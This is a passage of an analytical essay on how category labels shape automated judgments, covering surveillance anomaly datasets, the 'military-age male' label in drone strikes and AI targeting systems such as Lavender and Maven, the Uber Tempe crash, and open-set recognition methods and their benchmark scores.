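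Researchers have built this confusion into their test data. *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (Sultani, Chen and Shah, 2018) notes that the anomalies in two widely used sets of campus footage include skaters, cyclists and a wheelchair on a walkway. *ADOC*, a dataset of 24 hours of university campus video, lists a mobility scooter and a person on the grass among its examples of anomalies. A model scores higher on such a test if it treats a disabled person as an anomaly. At Willesden Green, a wheelchair also caused an alert, but the stated reason was that the station has no lift and staff wanted to offer help.

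Someone still has to decide what is normal, even without a list of forbidden events. Engineers choose which days to use for training, and the creators of a test set mark by hand which events a model should flag. *Avenue Dataset* (Lu, Shi and Jia, 2013) gives "strange action", "wrong direction" and "abnormal object" as examples of abnormal events. According to *ShanghaiTech Campus dataset*, the 47 abnormal events in the Avenue footage include loitering and running. TfL put loitering under safeguarding, as a possible sign that someone needed help, but in the Avenue dataset it is simply an abnormality.

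One improvement is to let the definition of abnormal behavior depend on the place. Northwestern Polytechnical University's *NWPU Campus dataset* covers 43 scenes and 28 classes of anomalous events, and an event can be normal in one scene and abnormal in another. A model can then learn, for instance, that a bicycle belongs on a road but not in a corridor. This is more realistic, but the dataset's creators have to make more judgments, because they must decide what is acceptable in each scene.

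How much these judgments matter depends on what staff do with an alert. If they treat it only as a prompt to look at something unusual, a single mistake does little harm. But the mistakes don't fall on people at random. A passenger who uses a wheelchair would attract a guard's attention every day, while most other passengers never would.

### Who chose the crimes in UCF-Crime

Sultani and colleagues recognized some of these problems. They argue that no definition of normal behavior can cover every case, and that the same act can be normal or anomalous depending on the conditions. They call anomalous behavior "quite subjective". They responded by training a model on examples of serious events as well as ordinary footage, for which they created UCF-Crime, a dataset of 1,900 surveillance videos totaling 128 hours. *Video Anomaly Detection in 10 Years* (2024), a survey of the field, describes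 the dataset as widely used.

Marking the exact moment of every robbery would have taken too long, so each training video has only one label, "anomalous" or "normal". The model divides every video into segments and gives each segment a score between 0 and 1. During training, it compares the highest-scoring segment of an anomalous video with the highest-scoring segment of a normal one. The main part of the quantity it tries to reduce is

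$$\ell = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \max_i f(a_i) + \max_i f(n_i)\right)$$

where $f(a_i)$ and $f(n_i)$ are the scores of the segments in the anomalous and the normal video. If the highest scores are 0.8 and 0.5, the result is 1 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.7, and training pushes the first score up and the second one down. Two further terms encourage the scores to change smoothly over time and to be high in only a few segments.

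The training labels don't specify what is wrong in an anomalous video or when it happens. The model has to find whatever separates anomalous videos from normal ones, and that could be something incidental. If many of the robberies take place at shop counters, for example, the model might learn to give counters a higher score.

The two groups come from a list of 13 events. Four are violent (abuse, assault, fighting and shooting), four are forms of theft (burglary, robbery, shoplifting and other stealing), three involve damage (arson, explosions and vandalism), and the other two are road accidents and arrests. Sultani and colleagues say they chose these events because of their "significant impact on public safety", and they don't describe consulting anyone else. The list brings fixed labels into an approach that was supposed to avoid them, and *A Survey of Single-Scene Video Anomaly Detection*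 (2020) points out that sorting anomalies into a fixed set of types is a different problem from the usual one in anomaly detection.

The dataset's web page, also titled *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*, defines each event. Some definitions are fairly easy to check. An assault becomes a fight if the victim hits back, and an explosion is something blowing apart. Others depend on facts that a camera may not show. Burglary requires an intention to steal, and stealing means taking property without permission. Someone who climbs through their own window after losing their keys could look the same as a burglar.

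"Abuse" also contains a value judgment. It covers "bad, cruel or violent behavior against children, old people, animals, and women", so annotators had to decide what is bad or cruel. The definition leaves out men who are not old, so their mistreatment can appear in the dataset only if it fits another event, such as assault.

"Arrest" is the oddest entry. The page defines it as police arresting individuals, which is often lawful and sometimes ends a danger to the public. But in the general task of separating anomalies from normal footage, an arrest has the same label as a robbery. Including arrests would be reasonable if "anomalous" meant only "worth a look", since they matter to someone monitoring a street. However, the page defines a normal event as one "where no crime occurred", so an anomaly seems to mean a crime. By that definition many road accidents would also be normal, yet they are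 on the list of anomalies.

Sultani and colleagues had ten annotators search the video sites YouTube and LiveLeak for phrases such as "car crash" in several languages and discard videos in which the anomaly was unclear. This is a sensible way to get clean training data, but it removes the cases where people disagree about whether anything is wrong, which are the ones a guard most needs help with. A model could therefore score very well on the remaining videos and still be useless for deciding whether two teenagers are fighting or playing.

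Later researchers adapt the list to their needs. *Human-Centric Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos Using YOLO-World and Spatio-Temporal Deep Learning* (2025) keeps only burglary, fighting, arson and explosion, because they differ clearly in appearance and meaning. Its "normal" class consists of routine activities such as walking, standing and casual interactions. Leaving out "arrest" and "abuse" removes the most doubtful definitions. But a model trained on these classes learns to treat standing as normal, so station operators who want to detect passengers standing still for ten minutes would have to add that rule themselves.

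## Labels that feed decisions to use force: "military-age male"

Soldiers watching people through a drone's camera have labelled some of them "military-age male", often shortened to MAM. These soldiers may have to decide whether to fire, and they usually can't walk over and talk to the people on their screens, as a station supervisor can with a passenger after a misleading alert.

The phrase "military-age male" refers to conscription. A government that drafts soldiers uses the category to count the men old enough to serve, without implying that any of them is fighting. *Military-Age Males in U.S Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare* (Shoker, 2018) traces how American officials used it under Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama. They applied it to all boys and men aged 16 and over, including civilians. It did not officially mean "combatant", but it singled out boys and men for different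 treatment, and when officials counted the dead, a male body could be enough to suggest a combatant.

Shoker finds it puzzling that the US military treated most local men as potential enemies, because its 2006 manual on counterinsurgency (fighting armed groups that live among civilians) told commanders to compete for the population's support. American officials wanted to separate fighters from civilians and collected huge amounts of data to do so, so Shoker doesn't attribute the practice to contempt for the law. But they relied on assumptions about gender to interpret the data. Their opponents wore no uniform, and sex and rough age were among the few things a drone's camera could show.

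The wording of "military-age male" condemns no one, so it is not obviously a thick concept like "cruel". An analyst can often check whether it correctly describes someone's sex and approximate age. It becomes a proxy, and a weak one, when someone takes it to mean "fighter". Afghanistan had an estimated 8.7 million men aged 15 to 64, according to Type Investigations (2013). If, hypothetically, 40,000 of them were insurgents, fewer than one man in 200 would have been a fighter. The share would be much higher among men near a gun battle, but then most of the evidence would come from their location.

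### How the United States counted the dead

In May 2012 the New York Times reported that the US government counted "all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants" unless explicit intelligence cleared them after their deaths. *Sex and Drone Strikes*, a 2014 paper from the disarmament groups Reaching Critical Will and Article 36, quotes the report and collects the official replies.

One of the president's aides called the account a "wild oversimplification". Another official defended a narrower rule, under which the US assumed that any man of fighting age was involved if he was in a house where it knew people were making explosives or plotting an attack. The Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, noted that officials did not deny presuming unknown men to be militants.

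A year later, the White House said in a footnote to a policy document that men of military age might be non-combatants, and that it did not deem all such men near a target to be combatants. This rules out a blanket rule, but not one that counts most of them as combatants or treats sex as one sign among several. The document covered only operations outside "areas of active hostilities", and it is unclear whether the footnote was about choosing targets or about counting bodies afterwards. The public has not seen the counting rule itself, and knows of it from a newspaper's sources and some partial denials.

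The dispute is over the default category, the one investigators use for people they are unsure about. The default would hardly matter if they could establish who everyone was. But after a missile hits a vehicle in a remote area, they may know very little about the men inside, and then the default determines most of the count.

### The opposite default in the law

International humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, has the reverse default. Article 50 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to consider that person a civilian. The United States has signed the protocol but never ratified it. Still, Type Investigations quotes a US Army manual with the same rule, and in 2023 the Defense Department revised its *Law of War Manual* to tell commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information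 indicates otherwise. The legal explainer *Who Counts as a Combatant* (2025) points out that labeling a civilian a combatant does not change that person's legal status.

The presumption doesn't require certainty, and lawyers disagree about how much doubt triggers it. It also applies to the decision to attack, whereas the reported rule applied to the count afterwards. A government could in principle follow both by treating an unknown man as a civilian when deciding whether to strike and counting him as a combatant afterwards.

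*Sex and Drone Strikes* objects to using sex in targeting at all, even in places where most men are militants, because people can't control their sex. This argument seems too broad, since people can't control their age either, and soldiers rightly use apparent age to avoid killing children. The paper argues more convincingly that, legally, being male is too loosely connected with fighting to remove the doubt that triggers the presumption of civilian status.

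### One strike, counted three ways

A hypothetical strike shows how much the default matters. It kills four fighters, all men, and six civilians: three men, two women and one child. Afterwards, nobody finds any evidence of whether the seven men were fighters.

| Counting rule | Combatants | Civilians | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Men are combatants unless cleared | 7 | 3 | 0 |
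| Everyone is a civilian unless shown to be a fighter | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Men stay "unknown" until there is evidence | 0 | 3 | 7 |

The reported rule gives 3 civilian deaths and the civilian default gives 10, when the actual number is 6. Without evidence, only the last row is justified, because it gives a range of 3 to 10.

The two defaults also reward different behavior. Under the reported rule, the number of civilian deaths on record is

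$$C = w + k + rm$$

where $w$ is the number of women killed, $k$ the number of children, $m$ the number of civilian men, and $r$ the share of those men whom later intelligence clears. In the example this is $2 + 1 + 3r$. An agency that never investigates has $r = 0$ and records 3 deaths, the lowest possible figure, while each innocent man it identifies makes its record look worse. If everyone counted as a civilian by default, the same agency could lower its figure only by finding out who the fighters were.

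The three missing deaths are also the ones a commander most needs to know about, because in each case someone mistook a civilian man for a fighter or failed to notice that he was a civilian. With $r = 0$, the record contains no such mistakes, however many strikes it covers. If the analysts became twice as bad at telling fighters from other men, the figures would not change. Officials who cited the low count as proof of careful targeting would be relying on a number that their own rule had produced.

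The published totals fit this explanation but don't prove it. In 2016 the US government acknowledged between 64 and 116 civilian deaths from its strikes in Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Libya from 2009 to 2015. Shoker compares this with the 380 to 801 estimated by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London-based group that tracked the strikes. The two counted similar total deaths, at least 2,436 and 2,753, so they mostly disagreed about who the dead were. Shoker attributes much of the gap to whether boys and men counted as civilians. The government said it had intelligence that outside groups lacked, which may also explain some of the gap. The Bureau counted everyone who did not bear arms as a civilian, a definition that has its own problems.

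### Four hours of video over Uruzgan

A label used after a strike can distort the record. We would need to know what analysts said to each other while they watched to see whether a label can also affect the strike itself, and armed forces almost never publish that. The main exception is an American attack in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, on February 21, 2010, which killed up to 23 civilians and injured 12 others, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan (2010).

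US special forces and Afghan troops had gone to a village before dawn to look for a Taliban explosives factory. Intercepted radio messages suggested that insurgents were preparing to attack them. Three vehicles were driving through the area, and a Predator drone crew at a base in Nevada followed them for nearly four hours. Analysts in Florida, called screeners, watched the same video and typed messages to the crew. The pilot radioed reports to a controller on the ground, who passed them to the commander. The people in the vehicles were Hazaras, an ethnic group that the Taliban had persecuted, and were traveling together for safety.

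Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* uses the transcripts to show that the crew first called the people they were watching "individuals", "passengers" and "guys". The crew switched to "MAMs" (military-age males) at 5:34 am, when they thought they saw a rifle. Within minutes the screeners reported children, and the words for those children changed as the reports passed from one person to the next.

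| Time | What people reported |
|---|---|
| 5:36–5:38 | The screeners report one child, then two |
| 5:38 | The pilot tells the controller about two "possible" children |
| 7:38 | The pilot reports 21 MAMs, no females and two "possible children" |
| 7:38–7:40 | The controller asks if they are teenagers or toddlers, and the crew settles on "adolescents" |
| About 8:40 | The pilot briefs the attack helicopters on about 21 MAMs and three rifles |
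| 8:46 | The helicopters attack |

Holder (2021) points out in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* that nothing on the screen changed in the two minutes between the description of "children" and that of "adolescents." The controller remarked that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. The crew also added the word "possible," which the screeners had not used. The pilot told investigators afterward that the crew did this when it was unsure of a screener's report, but the crew had no authority to alter those reports. In the part of the exchange that Type Investigations quotes, the pilot later briefed the helicopter crews without mentioning children.

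Two generals investigated the strike. Air Force General Robert Otto concluded that the crew's poor communication had let adolescents be "transformed into military aged males". Army General Timothy McHale found that everyone involved had assumed "all adult males were legitimate targets", along with teenagers old enough to fight. McHale also believed that the screeners' reports could have prevented the strike if the crew had passed them on properly.

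This is good evidence that the labels mattered, but they probably didn't start the attack. Before the drone arrived, the controller had called the vehicles "bad" and said the team would have to work on getting enough to engage. When the crew couldn't see weapons, they assumed the men were hiding them under their clothes, and they took the passengers' morning prayers as a sign that they were Taliban. "Military-age male" didn't appear in the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when troops may fire. In Holder's interpretation, the crew were looking for grounds for a strike they already favored and never seriously considered that the passengers might be civilians, but they did not knowingly mislabel children.

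On that reading, the label "21 MAMs" made it easier to proceed because it left out the two children, whose presence was a reason to stop and ask who was traveling with them. Holder warns that one case can't show how common this is, and that hardly any comparable transcripts are public. But the investigators treated much of the conversation as normal practice, which makes it less likely that this crew was unique.

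### What happened when the words changed

General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the forces in Afghanistan, banned "military-age male" soon after the attack because it implied that every adult man was a combatant. In 2012 an Army handbook listed the term as an example of "leading language" that might wrongly suggest hostile intent. Type Investigations found the term in later military documents.

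The international force in Afghanistan denied that its troops attacked people for being of military age, and said they attacked only in response to a hostile act or hostile intent. Some units seem to have followed that rule carefully. Colonel Roger Turner, who had commanded a Marine regiment in Helmand, said his troops didn't regard a man with a gun as hostile, because thousands of local soldiers and police carried weapons when off duty.

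Using a different label didn't necessarily prevent the same mistake, though. After an airstrike in Kapisa province in 2012, an American general described the targets as "adult-sized Afghan males" who had been carrying weapons and moving purposefully. According to press reports, they were children. The general expressed regret for the deaths of "eight young Afghans", but the international force later said an investigation had found the claims of civilian casualties unfounded.

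On April 1, 2018, a US strike near El Buur in Somalia killed a woman and a child. Analysts had recorded everyone in the vehicle as an "adult male", a label that, unlike "military-age male", does not refer to military service. They had argued about how many people were in the vehicle, but not about anyone's sex or age. More experienced analysts found the woman and the child later, when they had time to watch the footage repeatedly.

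The analysts at El Buur applied their label to people it didn't fit, an error that better footage or more time could have corrected. Neither could have corrected the assumption McHale found at Uruzgan, because most of those 21 people may well have been men of military age, and the error was to conclude from this that they were fighters.

### Where a label enters an AI targeting system

Armies now use software to suggest whom to attack. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) breaks that process into stages, which helps show what a label like "military-age male" could and couldn't legitimately be used for.

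- In legal qualification, lawyers and commanders decide which people or groups the law allows them to attack, such as active members of an armed group.
- In classification, a person or a program decides whether a particular individual belongs to one of those groups, using features that someone has selected.
- In identification, soldiers or sensors establish that the person at a certain place is the individual on the list.

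A mistake at one stage can undo careful work at the others. In Wolf's example, lawyers study a factory thoroughly and judge it a lawful target, but pilots then confuse it with a similar building because they have orders to fly very high. Likewise, if the lawyers' decision was wrong, more accurate software will only find the wrong people more reliably.

The law doesn't allow attacks on people for being men, so "military-age male" can't be the answer at the first stage and can enter only as a feature in the second or third. Wolf distinguishes features that make someone a lawful target, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group, from proxy features that tend to go with them. A uniform is a proxy, and an excellent one in a conventional war. Insurgents don't wear uniforms, so software has to combine many weak signs.

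Wolf then describes the trade-off this creates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an armed group has 1,000 members and that only half of them show every sign on the list. A program that requires a complete match flags 500 members and 5 civilians. If it accepts a partial match, it flags 800 members and 200 civilians. The looser standard flags 300 more members, but also 195 more civilians. Choosing between the two standards is again a matter of inductive risk.

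The law requires only feasible checks. Wolf interprets this as weighing the civilians a check would save against its military drawbacks, such as slower operations or missed targets. Nobody can weigh these without measuring how many of the people flagged are civilians. An army that counted dead men as combatants by default could not get that number from its own records of past strikes.

### Lavender

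The best-known example is Lavender, a system the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. Almost everything publicly known about it comes from an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine, based on anonymous Israeli intelligence sources. Wolf uses the article as an illustration and takes no position on whether it is accurate.

According to the article, Lavender analyzed information on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave nearly everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned from data about known members. Media reports mention signs such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or often changing phones or addresses. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. Before adding the person to the target list, a human operator reportedly checked only whether the target was male.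 The groups had no known female operatives, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake.

The Israeli military denied this account, saying that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must verify each target independently. There has been no public audit to settle the matter. Both sides therefore agree that some system for handling such data exists, but the scores, the threshold and the single check remain allegations.

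If the report is right, the check was nearly useless for protecting civilian men. In an invented example, a list of 1,000 people includes 100 civilians, and the operator removes all the women but none of the men. If 50 of the civilians are women, the share of civilians on the list falls from 10% to about 5%. But a program trained on a group with no known women is likely to pick out mostly men. If only 5 of the civilians are women, the share falls to about 9.5%.

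Wolf says that a human check helps only if it can find the software's mistakes, for instance by using information the software did not have. Checking whether someone is male can reveal a mistake only when the person is a woman. An operator who sees a man has learned nothing about whether he is a fighter, but can still tick the box and move on as if the man had been verified.

Lavender reportedly sorted records about people rather than images. A vision system could have the same weakness if it detected a person in a video and the operator had to decide only whether that person was a man.

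### What is public about Project Maven's labels

The most prominent military vision program is the Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led it, said that year it would start with 38 classes of objects. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the list. In 2024 an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped locate rocket launchers in Yemen and ships in the Red Sea.

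The categories in public military datasets are also mostly objects. xView, a set of labeled satellite images that two US defense agencies released in 2018, has 60 categories, including "bus" and "helipad" but none for people. This is weak evidence about how drone images are labeled, because drone cameras can capture people far more clearly than those satellites can.

No known public document shows "military-age male" as an output of Maven or any other military vision model. The evidence for the label comes from what people said on the radio, wrote in reports and counted after strikes. Most military label sets are secret, so some model may have used it. If the software reports only "person", an analyst can still add "military-age male", as the Predator crew did at Uruzgan.

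Maven has since grown into a much broader system, built by Palantir. Newsweek (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reported that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran that began in February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. None of these accounts reveals which labels Maven's models attach to people, or whether such labels played any part.

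### The case for quick, coarse labels

Soldiers have good reasons to use short, rough categories. A commander who may be under attack needs to know within seconds roughly how many people are approaching and whether they could fight, and a missed fighter may go on to kill someone. Infrared video from a distant drone often shows little more than shapes, and armed groups deliberately dress and live like the civilians around them. There is also far too much footage to describe carefully. Shoker reports that the US Air Force collected about 24 years' worth of video in 2009 alone.

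Coarse labels can also protect people. The screeners at Uruzgan could not have fully described everyone in the vehicles, but they could quickly type "child", and that label was the best chance anyone had of stopping the attack. A rule against guessing age and sex from video would have prevented that warning as well as the label "MAM".

These points justify short labels, but not "military-age male." "Twenty-one adults, three possible rifles, two children" takes only a moment longer to say than the pilot's briefing, and it doesn't imply that the adults are soldiers. The need for speed also can't excuse what happened at Uruzgan, where the crew watched for almost four hours. In its own review of El Buur, the military found that analysts had felt pressure to report quickly, and recommended reminding them that accuracy was more important than speed.

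The stronger military objection is that an accurate label, such as "adult, status unknown", may be useless to a commander who has to decide whether to fire. But if a group is already firing on troops, the shooting itself can justify a response, without any inference from the attackers' sex. The label "military-age male" influences the decision most when there is no hostile act, which is also when the presumption of civilian status matters most.

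Commanders could therefore let analysts use rough labels to decide where to look, but require separate evidence of conduct or membership before anyone attacks. They would also need to keep "unknown" as a separate category from the first report to the final casualty count, and they would lose some targets as a result. A closed-set classifier would not include this category unless its designers had built in a way to reject an input.

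## Handling what fits no label: open-set recognition

At 9:58 pm on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg. She was 49 and pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk, according to WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019).

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published what the car's software had recorded. The sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, and the software tracked her until impact. The software had four labels for objects: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other", for unknown objects.

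| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
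| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never labeled her a pedestrian. Unlike a closed-set classifier, which must pick a known category, it could output "other", and it did so several times. The problem was largely how Uber's engineers had programmed it to treat each label.

The software predicted where an object would go from its earlier positions and the goal assigned to its label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was expected to continue along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software assumed it would stay where it was and ignored it unless it was already in the car's path. The software also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed, so each time it relabeled Herzberg as she walked across the road, it treated her as something that had just appeared.

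Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no assigned goal either. The software could still predict that they would cross, but only from their movements and only if it had continually labeled them as pedestrians. The NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalking. Uber knew that people crossed in the middle of the road, because its test drivers occasionally encountered them and driver training covered such crossings.

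The labels were one of several causes. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but held off braking for a second, a delay Uber had introduced because it was worried about false alarms. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulations that Volvo ran afterwards. The operator in the driver's seat was streaming a television show, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

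Researchers have worked more on detecting inputs that fit no category than on deciding what to do with them. Open-set recognition is the task of classifying inputs from known categories while rejecting inputs that belong to none of them. A related field, out-of-distribution detection, looks more broadly for inputs that come from a different source than the training data, which can include a cartoon of a familiar animal. Both differ from the anomaly detection described earlier, which can flag an unusual member of a known category, such as a rare kind of bus.

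### How much lies outside the list

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the task its first formal definition in 2013. They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times N_{\text{training}}}{N_{\text{testing}} + N_{\text{target}}}}$$

$N_{\text{training}}$ is the number of categories in the training data, $N_{\text{target}}$ the number the system has to identify, and $N_{\text{testing}}$ the number that appear in the test. Suppose engineers train a car's software on 8 categories, all of which it has to identify, and then test it on 32 (the original 8 and 24 others). Openness is then $1 - \sqrt{16/40}$, or about 0.37. If the test contained only the original 8, openness would be 0.

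Openness depends on how the tester divides objects into categories. If the tester merged the 24 unfamiliar categories into 16, for example by treating trams and trains as one, openness would fall to 0.29 even though the pictures were the same. Nobody knows how many categories there are on a real street, so the measure is better suited to describing an experiment than a place.

The difficulty of open-set recognition depends more on how closely the unfamiliar categories resemble the familiar ones than on how many there are. A car trained to recognize buses, for example, will have more trouble with a tram than with a hundred kinds of fruit. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) increased the number of unfamiliar categories in a test from 1,000 to 10,000, and performance fell by only about 0.6%. It fell by 5 to 6% when they chose unfamiliar categories that were more similar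 to the familiar ones.

Scheirer and colleagues' other definition, open-space risk, has lasted better because it explains why ordinary classifiers go wrong. A classifier trained to separate buses from cars draws a boundary between them, and everything on the bus side becomes a bus, however little it resembles the buses in the training data. Open-space risk is the share of this territory that lies far from any training example:

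$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $f(x)$ is 1 wherever the classifier labels $x$ "bus" and 0 elsewhere. $S_O$ is a large region that includes all the training buses, and $O$ is the part of that region far from those buses.

A classifier that uses only length might be trained on buses between 8 and 14 meters long and call anything longer than 7 meters a bus. If we consider lengths up to 47 meters, the label covers a range of 40 meters. If anything beyond 15 meters counts as far from the training buses, 32 of those 40 meters are open space, and the risk is 0.8. Scheirer and colleagues reduced this kind of risk by adding a second boundary on the far side. With that boundary at 17 meters, the label covers only 10 meters, of which 2 are open space. The risk falls to 0.2, and the classifier no longer labels a 30-meter tram as a bus.

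Unfortunately, the classifier also no longer recognizes an 18-meter articulated bus as a bus. A tighter boundary excludes more objects from unknown classes, but also more unusual members of the known class, so Scheirer and colleagues minimize a weighted sum of open-space risk and errors on the training data. The designer chooses the weight and decides what counts as "far" from the training examples. A 12-meter tram would still pass both boundaries, because the classifier uses only length and the tram is as long as a bus.

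### Ways to reject an input

The oldest and simplest rule for neural networks is to reject an input if its highest probability is below a threshold. This rule can't distinguish between the two pictures in the earlier table of bus scores, which both came out as "bus, 63%" even though their raw scores were 2.0 and −3.0.

A threshold on the highest raw score would separate them. So would the energy score, which combines the raw scores $x_j$ for all the labels:

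$$E = -\log \sum_j e^{x_j}$$

For the first picture, the exponentials add up to 11.76, which gives an energy of −2.46. Every score for the second picture is 5 points lower, so its energy is 5 points higher, at 2.54. High energy means no label received much support. A threshold of 0 would accept the first picture and reject the second.

OpenMax (2016), which Vaze and colleagues call the first deep-learning method for open-set recognition, gives "unknown" its own probability. For each category, it averages the network's outputs over the training pictures and records how far each picture's output is from that average. It then fits a curve to the largest distances, using the statistics of extreme events such as floods. For a new picture, OpenMax uses the curve to estimate how unusual the picture's distance would be for a real member of the category. The more unusual the distance, the more of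 the category's score OpenMax moves to "unknown".

The first picture scored 2.0 for "bus", 1.0 for "truck" and 0.5 for "car". If the curve for buses gives a 90% chance that the picture is too far from the average bus, a simplified version that adjusts only the top label leaves "bus" with 0.2 and moves the other 1.8 to "unknown". Converting the four scores to probabilities as before gives 52% for "unknown", 23% for "truck", 14% for "car" and 10% for "bus".

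Other methods use distance directly. One compares a picture's features, the numbers the network computes before its final scores, with those of the nearest training pictures. Another measures the distance to each category's average and adjusts for how much each feature normally varies. This is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d_c(x) = (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

$\phi(x)$ is the list of features, $\mu_c$ is the average for category $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. Suppose there are only two features and they are unrelated. A picture differs from the average bus by 4 on the first feature, which has a standard deviation of 4, and by 2 on the second, which has a standard deviation of 0.5. These are differences of one and four standard deviations, so the distance is 1² + 4², or 17. The second difference is smaller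 but adds much more to the distance, because the training pictures hardly vary on that feature.

Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, combine this idea with the raw score. Their method, also called GHOST, records the average and the typical variation of every feature separately for each category, using only training pictures that the network classified correctly. For a new picture, it takes the winning category, adds up how many standard deviations each feature is from that category's average, and divides the raw score $z$ by the total:

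$$\gamma = \frac{z}{s}, \qquad s = \sum_{d} \frac{|\phi_d - \mu_d|}{\sigma_d}$$

The picture in the last example has a total of 1 + 4 = 5. If its raw score for "bus" is 3.0, dividing by the total gives a final score of 0.6. An ordinary bus with a lower raw score of 2.0 and a total of 1.6 gets 1.25. A threshold of 1 would therefore accept the ordinary bus and reject the other picture, even though the other picture has the higher raw score. Real networks have far more than two features; one network in the tests had 1,280.

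A few months later some of the same researchers described another method, *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025). A network computes the score for "bus" by multiplying each feature by a weight, and many of the weights are close to zero. An overhead power collector might be strong evidence of a tram, but a network that has never had to recognize trams may give it almost no weight, so it hardly lowers the score for "bus". The researchers argue that a good rejection method needs the features both before and after this weighting. Their method compares both sets with the category's averages and multiplies the similarity by the raw score, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

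### Scoring the methods

Most papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen known picture gets a higher "known" score than a randomly chosen unknown one, so guessing would give 50%. Suppose three known pictures score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unknown ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The known picture scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%.

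AUROC covers all possible thresholds, but anyone who uses the system has to pick one. FPR95 is a more practical measure. The tester sets the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of the known pictures, then counts how many unknown pictures it also accepts. Neither measure shows whether the accepted pictures received the right label. The open-set classification rate (OSCR) accounts for this by comparing, at each threshold, the share of known pictures that the system accepts and labels correctly with the share of unknown pictures that it accepts.

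Rabinowitz and colleagues tested GHOST in early 2025 on networks trained with ImageNet's 1,000 competition categories. These are the results for a large network called MAE-H on four collections of unknown pictures.

| Unknown pictures | Highest probability: AUROC / FPR95 | Highest raw score: AUROC / FPR95 | GHOST: AUROC / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 87% / 52% | 82% / 49% | 95% / 26% |
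| NINCO | 83% / 65% | 79% / 62% | 91% / 47% |
| ImageNet-21K, easy | 80% / 65% | 75% / 63% | 84% / 58% |
| ImageNet-21K, hard | 75% / 75% | 71% / 74% | 81% / 62% |

The NINCO row is probably the most informative, because researchers built that collection to contain nothing from the 1,000 categories. GHOST clearly outperforms the simple rules on it, with an AUROC of 91%, but at the usual threshold it still gives a known label to 47% of the unknown pictures.

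For COSTARR's main results, from August 2025, the researchers fixed the threshold in advance on separate pictures, as a company would have to do before putting a system on the road. Using the Hiera-H network on the NINCO pictures, COSTARR reached an overall accuracy of 78.8%, compared with 75.8% for the best earlier open-set method tested and 74.4% for the highest-probability rule. The comparison did not include GHOST, so we can't tell from these figures which of the two is better.

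Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues found in *Open Horizons* (December 2025) that the choice of network can matter far more than the choice of rule. They used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, and treated six as known and four as unknown. With an older network, ResNet-50, the energy score reached an AUROC of 65%, while the Mahalanobis distance reached 48%, slightly worse than guessing. With CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, all four rules they tried scored between 84% and 88%.

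The unknown categories included frogs and trucks, which were new only to the final classifier. CLIP, the network underneath, had surely learned about both from its captions. This helps engineers who can use such a network, but the test shows little about how well the system would handle something that nobody had ever photographed and described. Even with CLIP, the system had to reject 38% of the known pictures to reject 95% of the unknown ones using the energy score.

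### Is a good classifier enough?

Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers that are better at recognizing their own categories also tend to be better at noticing when something belongs to none of them. They trained three methods on the standard small datasets and compared each one's accuracy on known categories with its AUROC for rejecting unknown ones. The correlation was 0.95. For a varied group of networks trained on ImageNet, it was 0.88 when the unknown categories resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they did not.

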